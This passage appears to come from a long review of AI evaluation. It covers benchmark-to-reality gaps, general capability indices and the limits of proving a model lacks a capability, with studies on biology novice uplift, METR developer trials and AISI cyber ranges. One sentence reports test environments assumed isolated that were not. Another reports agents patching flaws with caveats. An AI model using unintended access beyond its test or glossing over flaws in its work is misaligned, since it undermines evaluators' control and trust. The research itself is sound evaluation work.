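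Researchers know less about what patients do with the advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of how people use chatbots to decide whether they need care mostly recorded intentions rather than behaviour.

### Novices in a laboratory

Models also score well on written tests of biology, sometimes better than experts. Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and some developers have set capability thresholds for that risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written scores carry over to laboratory work.

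Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model parts of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

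Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes in the whole trial are too few to rule out an effect of AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

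Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. It still suggests that a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely.

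The participants with AI also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, though these stages are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. A gap of that size could be due to chance, but among people who attended nearly every session the gap was larger and statistically significant.

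The low success rates were probably due in part to a lack of physical skill. A model can describe sterile technique, but the novice still has to carry it out and recognise by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Prompting may have mattered too, since the participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task, and a beginner had little chance of noticing.

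The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only in the last fifteen days. The developers' safety filters were off, so participants faced fewer refusals than the public would. But they had no specialised biology tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Programmers who knew their projects

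*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial with software developers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before this decision, they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several.

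The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%. Asking users whether a system helps them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

These developers were already fast, as were the maintainers who far outpaced outside contractors in METR's timing experiment. A tool that would help a contractor could therefore easily slow these developers down. The projects were also large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They do not claim that the result would hold in other settings or with better models.

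METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). A negative number in the table means the work took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
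| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than the table shows. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have affected who took part.

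### Would the maintainers accept the repair?

The slowdown had surprised METR partly because models could already solve about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Real projects use tests, but they also have maintainers who decide whether to merge a proposed repair into the program.

In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark to review 296 repairs written by AI. The repairs came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so none is newer than 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each repair. To see how much their judgement varied, it also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

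METR adjusts for this inconsistency by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose repairs the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

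The benchmark's instructions did not state those conventions, and the tests could not check them. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable repairs, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. A project that gave the same model its conventions in writing might get quite different results. But it could not write down everything, because maintainers who reject a third of their projects' own past repairs do not seem to apply one fixed standard.

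Passing the tests may be enough for the online shop's owner if the programmer never has to change the checkout code again. But if the programmer has to maintain the code for years, a verbose fix will make that work harder, even though customers won't notice.

### What happened to the extra code?

Once AI lets developers write code faster, the speed of human review may limit output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged changes within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that starts before most of the staff used AI and includes the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

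The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other events at the company could have caused some of that rise. To separate these from the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied the number of changes by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the estimate still depends on the assumption that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, and one was not statistically significant.

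Proposed changes across the company increased 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automatic review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden loss of quality, though this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

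The gains were also expensive and uneven. Spending on Claude Code per proposed change rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer parts of the company's software, but by only 12% in parts created before 2022 (not statistically significant). The weaker effect in older code fits the slowdown METR found in mature projects. The researchers regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry, because the company set no limit on spending and strongly encouraged its staff to use AI.

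In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

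The researchers explain this pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

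(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code and H the human effort, each set to 1 at the start. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even with an unlimited amount of code, it could never exceed 1.26.

Demirer and colleagues infer the elasticity from the shrinking gains themselves, so it is not independent evidence of a human bottleneck. The gains would also shrink if the extra changes were less valuable than the old ones. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They cannot tell whether the added apps were poor or people had not found them yet. Either way, a model's score on programming tasks would be a bad guide to how much more software people use.

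### Research with no marking scheme

The difficulty remains when AI works with little human involvement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work mostly alone on the questions behind two research papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

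Both reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments with hardly any help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. In most tests of AI research skills, the agent has to improve a given number, which shows whether it is making progress. Here the agents had to decide for themselves which ideas deserved more work and when the evidence was good enough. They gave up promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats rather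 than changing the research.

A larger budget would probably not have helped, because both agents spent less than half of their money for the model. The harness doesn't seem to explain the failure either. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. But they credited the agents with some interesting minor findings, and AI reviewers raised largely the same objections. The study gives good reason not to infer research ability from engineering ability, but much weaker evidence about how often agents would fail on other questions.

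### When people get more than the test predicts

In most of these studies, people got less from a system than would be expected from its test score. Users can also get more than expected if they give the system more time or tools, or run more copies of it, than the testers did.

Some developers in METR's second trial ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes alone and 75 minutes with an agent, but the agent needs the programmer's attention for only 20 of those minutes. A trial that timed one task after another would find that AI made the work take 25% longer. But with three agents running at once, the programmer would finish three tasks in about 75 minutes instead of 180.

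Experience with the tools can matter as much as the number of agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. In a comparison with looser controls for the calendar month, developers produced about twice as much nine months after adopting AI as they had before. A trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of that gain. The models also improved during those months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of developers' growing use.

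Some people also use AI for work they would otherwise rarely do. Managers at the company had the largest proportional gain, about 86%, and the researchers think AI let people who had written little code contribute more. A test that compares a model with a skilled programmer does not measure this benefit, because without AI these managers would probably have left most of the programming to others.

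A system may have more opportunities during a test than the testers intended. In 2026, some test environments that evaluators had assumed were isolated turned out not to be. Outside a test, users can add tools deliberately. The novices in the biology trial had general-purpose models, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems trained on genetic data and laboratory protocols make far fewer errors in tasks such as sequence analysis. Such a system might help with the DNA task, where the models' mistakes were part of the problem, but do much less for a beginner with unsteady hands.

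## Can one general score replace a stated task?

A company that buys access to a model for all its staff cannot list every task they will give it, and a government cannot list everything the public will try. Both would like a single score for the model's general capability. People already use similar scores to judge one another. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can learn something about an applicant from a test that contains none of the job's tasks. If AI models' skills are correlated in the same way, the tester's choice of tasks matters much less.

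### Ability over all environments

An ambitious way to avoid choosing a task is to count every possible one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. After each action the agent takes, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. The agent should always guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The shop's discount fault also fits this format, with a reward when the checkout charges the right price.

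An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. If one finds a reward of 0.9 per step almost at once, while the other explores for 80 steps and then gets 1 per step, the first is ahead after 100 steps and behind after 1,000. Researchers usually discount later rewards, but each discount rate gives a different measure, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no adjustable parameter. They therefore include only environments where the total reward, and so V, can't exceed 1.

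K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, and each further bit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore count most, and the sum stays finite although there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

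Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. But if the definition works, a model's general capability is a definite quantity that people can try to estimate without naming a task.

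### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) assumes a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for many purposes, but the formula for universal intelligence puts it in the exponent, so a 20-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

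Suppose one environment rewards an agent only for always pressing left, and another only for always pressing right. On one machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 3 and 6 bits long, which gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/64. From these two environments, an agent that always presses left scores 0.125 and an agent that always presses right scores 0.016. On a machine where the program lengths are swapped, the agents' scores are swapped too, and neither machine is the correct one.

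Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem can be arbitrarily severe. They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing left, and construct a reference machine that gives great weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. On a suitable machine of this kind, always pressing left scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter himself had co-proposed, is entirely subjective.

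These machines are contrived, and the result would matter less if somebody found a natural machine to use as the standard. Leike and Hutter report that people have tried and that no answer is in sight. Legg and Hutter removed the discount rate but left open the bigger choice of which machine to use. Until a natural machine is found, that choice determines which environments count, much as a task frame does.

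*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but objects to using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The razor is advice about what to believe. Even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment is worth more to anyone. The shop's owner, for example, has no reason to care about the length of the shortest program that could simulate the checkout.

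### No free lunch

A general score cannot distinguish between methods of prediction if it gives every environment the same weight, although equal weighting may seem fairer. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. For example, a tester might show the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and ask for the third. Each opening pair appears in two of the eight possible strings, once followed by 0 and once by 1, so any fixed rule for guessing is right on exactly four of the eight. A rule that repeats the second digit therefore scores the same as one that always chooses the opposite digit.

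The theorems are compatible with general ability in the real world, where some patterns are much more common than others. If 000 and 111 each turn up a quarter of the time and the other six three-digit strings share the remaining half equally, predicting that the next digit will repeat the last one is right two times in three, while the opposite rule is right only one time in three. One system can be better than another at nearly everything people are likely to ask of it, but its lead depends on which problems turn up, so a general score needs an assumption about how common different problems are.

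One could avoid using weights by calling an agent good if no other agent does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this condition, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy does too, provided that all computable environments count. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth will beat AIXI on Earth. For example, Google's driving software would drive a car more safely than AIXI, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

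### Learning within a scope

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC-AGI test, explicitly includes a range of tasks in his definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has practised.

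Suppose two systems each repair 70% of a shop's faults, one after training on a million checkout faults and the other after training on a hundred. They are equally skilled, but if they began with the same knowledge, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. Chollet controls for practice because enough of it can produce high skill at any task in a system that barely generalises.

Whether to measure learning or skill depends on how the score will be used. Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do little, is as intelligent as an adult, and trace the disagreement to how long the child gets to learn. An owner whose checkout is losing money today needs a system that already has the skill to fix it, while a company that will give a system unfamiliar work for years may care more about how well it learns. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply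 to Chollet written as a dialogue, raises doubts about whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence.

Chollet recommends using human intelligence, and the basic knowledge people start with, as the standard for general AI. That scope is very broad, but it still excludes some abilities, such as a bat's skill at echolocation.

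### One number from 38 benchmarks

Models that score well on one existing benchmark tend to score well on others. When Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But if scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will still rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 23% of the time.

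Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is close to the Rasch model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, GPT-4, whose estimated capability is 1.60, should score 23%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 88%.

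The steepness depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well but can't separate much weaker or much stronger ones. If their difficulty varies, the test covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

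This method can compare two models that never took the same test, because other models that took several tests link the benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI scales the published index to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, but theirs fits benchmark scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average, and for 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. Their number also predicts results that were not used to calculate it. The researchers used about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon to relate capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then tested the relation on the remaining models,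 where it accounted for 85% of the variation. When they used each of 18 single benchmarks instead, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software work as METR's suite does, predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing their average every time.

This is good evidence for a general score, because a broad average predicted performance on one kind of task better than a test of nearly the same kind. Six of the single benchmarks beat the index, but none of those comparisons had more than 13 models, so the results may be due to chance. The index also depends little on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models gain 0.55 units of capability a year. When they dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the new estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also found that models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which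 AI companies report results than on those for which they don't. That difference is less than a quarter of a year's progress and could be due to chance.

### Why are strong models strong at most things?

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size predicts vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. But shoe size is almost no help in predicting which of two ten-year-olds reads better. A model's release date may play the same role as a child's age, since newer models are generally built with more computing power and better training. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose scores span many years will tend to correlate for this reason. METR's results, for example, run from a version of GPT-2 released in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

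Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for variation in benchmark scores beyond a common factor. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and completing long office tasks, but worse than expected at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title.

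The essay describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and its developer pays to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but skill is fungible in Baldwin's sense only in the deep world, where an improvement made for one purpose also serves others.

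The essay takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks, and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. A benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has worked on would be a better test, but outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual because they don't know what the models were trained on. In either world, a general score should predict fairly well how a model does at repairing a checkout, because developers train models for that sort of work. For buyers whose work no developer has thought to include, the score would be much less useful in the contingent world.

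Studies disagree on how many general factors there are. According to a review by the ADeLe Team, a group that develops an alternative method, there was one in Ilić's 2023 study, two in the Epoch AI essay, and three in the study by Burnell and colleagues, who called them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. These studies analysed different models and different tests. A study of this kind can detect an ability only if the models in its sample differ in it. If all of them write fluent English, no factor for fluency appears, even though almost every task requires it. Psychologists keep finding similar factors in people because human populations are stable enough, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months.

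### When the ranking flips

The direction of the formula's largest errors varies with the model family and the test. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

When systems have uneven skills, their overall ranking can depend on the mix of tests. Suppose that system A scores 90 on software tasks and 40 on tasks that involve reading a screen, while system B scores 60 and 65. If software has a share w of the total weight, A's overall score is 40 + 50w and B's is 65 − 5w. The two scores are equal when w is 5/11, or about 45%, so A ranks higher only if software has more weight than that.

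| Benchmarks in the index | Software's weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 software, 5 screen | 50% | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 5 software, 6 screen | 45.5% | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| 5 software, 7 screen | 41.7% | 60.8 | 62.9 |

Somebody could move from the first row to the last by splitting two of the screen benchmarks in half and counting each half separately, without writing any new questions. Epoch's index is not a plain average, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same weakness, since splitting a benchmark into two similar parts roughly doubles its influence.

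The unevenness is much greater when models are compared with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) adds human results to data like Epoch's. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in tests such as the original ARC-AGI, which are hard for many models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled people working outside their own subject score 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scores 94.6%. A single general score would rank people and these models in the same order on both tests, so it cannot represent these results.

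The study therefore gives each person or model four abilities, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. At the end of August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, they placed the leading models above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on puzzles. The number four is uncertain, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and repeated runs of the analysis produced different abilities unless assumptions were added, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with those assumptions, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently from the other runs. But the two orderings that a single index cannot reproduce do not depend on this analysis, because they appear in the raw scores.

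### Order without distance

People may agree that one model is better than another but have no way to say how much better. Epoch AI holds that its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these distances come from the formula and not from the models. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, the formula's logistic curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% as one unit of capability and a rise from 73% to 88% as another. A linear formula would make the first step about one and a half times as large as the second, while keeping the models in the same order.

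The data don't show which of the two curves is better. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, the line accounted for 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The essay's author concedes that the choice of curve only modestly affects the overall picture of progress.

A bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish the models of their day. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024. At about the same time, developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, and researchers began publishing many new tests of reasoning and programming. The essay suggests that the new tests may separate the new models more finely than the old tests separated the old ones, which could make steady progress look faster. Its author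 calculates that the newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep, meaning that scores rise more for the same gain in capability. The author calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration measured with steeper tests would produce the same pattern.

Progress looks different when capability is measured in hours. In the data from Ho and colleagues, adding a fixed amount to a model's capability score multiplies its time horizon by a fixed factor. The usual yearly gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long, so progress that follows a straight line in capability units follows an exponential curve in hours. According to the essay, if hours were the true measure, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would, oddly, be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long.

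Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so thermometers made with them disagreed about the size of a degree, and establishing a proper scale took a long exchange between theory and measurement. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so "twice as capable" has no agreed meaning until somebody names a unit, such as hours of work or the odds of success, and each of those requires a task. "More capable" can be meaningful without a unit, but in the example of systems A and B it still requires weights.

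### Starting from what a task demands

The ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") Team describes a model by 18 abilities instead of one. The abilities include comprehension, attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences, and experts wrote a scale for each. An annotator uses the scales to rate how much of each ability a question requires. The researchers then record how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives the model a profile. To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they compare the question's demands with the profile. Because the ratings depend only on a question's content, this method avoids Voudouris and colleagues' objection to item response theory.

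The team tested the predictions on 15 models using a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks the method had not seen before, and no model's figure fell by more than 0.05. Most of what the method had learned therefore carried over to new tasks, as a general description of a model should allow.

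These figures come from the method's own developers, in an article urging others to adopt it. The strongest of the 15 models were GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, both far behind the models of late 2026, and the developers call for an updated version. AUROC measures only whether the method puts the questions in the right order. A method could score well on it and still give the shop's owner an estimate of 90% for a repair whose true chance of success is 60%.

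The same scales can show which abilities a benchmark tests. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed the abilities its designers claimed to measure and the abilities its questions actually measured, then calculated what share of all the listed abilities appeared on both lists. The highest share was 40%, and for nine benchmarks it was zero. An average of benchmarks grouped by their labels may therefore measure quite different abilities from those the labels name.

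An ADeLe profile is general in that its makers can draw it up before anyone has chosen a task. But it yields a forecast only after an annotator has rated a particular question. The method therefore still requires a specified task, though describing each task takes much less work than running a separate test for it.

Researchers also had to choose the 18 abilities on the list, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Google DeepMind have published different lists. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check the resulting predictions, which again requires tasks.

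### The frame inside the index

Epoch's index also has a task frame, which a reader can reconstruct from its documentation. Epoch AI says that one version combines 41 benchmarks, and that it prefers those that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses the index to study how academic papers describe AI, the benchmarks fall into five groups: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can excel in its own field and still get a low score on the index. It also publishes separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

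The index also depends on conditions of use. Where a model has several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. A model's price and speed don't count. An index value of 150 therefore describes how well a model does on these kinds of tests, mostly at its best recorded settings. People who quote the number leave out these tasks and conditions, which somebody else chose, as they do with composite indices of national power. The number can then seem not to depend on any particular tasks or conditions.

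This does less harm the further apart the models are. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 is 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Only a very strange choice of tasks would put GPT-4 first, so a person can call GPT-5 more capable without naming a task. The weak form of the Sprouts' claim has little force in such a case. But the ten most capable models in the same data were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. If a buyer is choosing among those ten, a different mix of software, image and mathematics tasks could easily change which one comes first.

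## Can testing show that a system lacks a capability?

Safety decisions often depend on the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. A developer might release a model with light safeguards because testers never got it to complete a serious cyberattack. Such a claim is much harder to support than a claim that a model can do something. For Harding and Sharadin, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions, so a tester only has to find one such set to show that it can. To show that it cannot, the tester would have to rule out every combination of prompts, tools and budgets that anybody could arrange, and nobody has tried most of them.

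The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained both kinds of result when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on two simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A system is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck, so even one success would have shown that this system could do the task under the test conditions, which included a budget of 100 million tokens and no defenders.

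The model never completed the other network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the network's ordinary office computing, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Ruling out a low success rate takes many failed attempts. A system that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, since 0.74¹⁰ is 0.05. To rule out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 attempts that all fail. The result would apply only to the harness, prompt and budget used in those attempts.

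### When more tokens turn failure into success

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a model's capability as a curve that shows how its score changes with the token budget. If the curve is still rising when testing stops, the score is only a lower bound. On AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. No model completed the range called The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none of them could.

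A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that AI systems use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The choice of budget can therefore greatly affect the estimated rate of progress, whereas METR's estimate hardly changed between 50% and 80% success.

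Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models given much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The table gives the average gain over the usual budget, or over the highest usual budget where testers' budgets vary.

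| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
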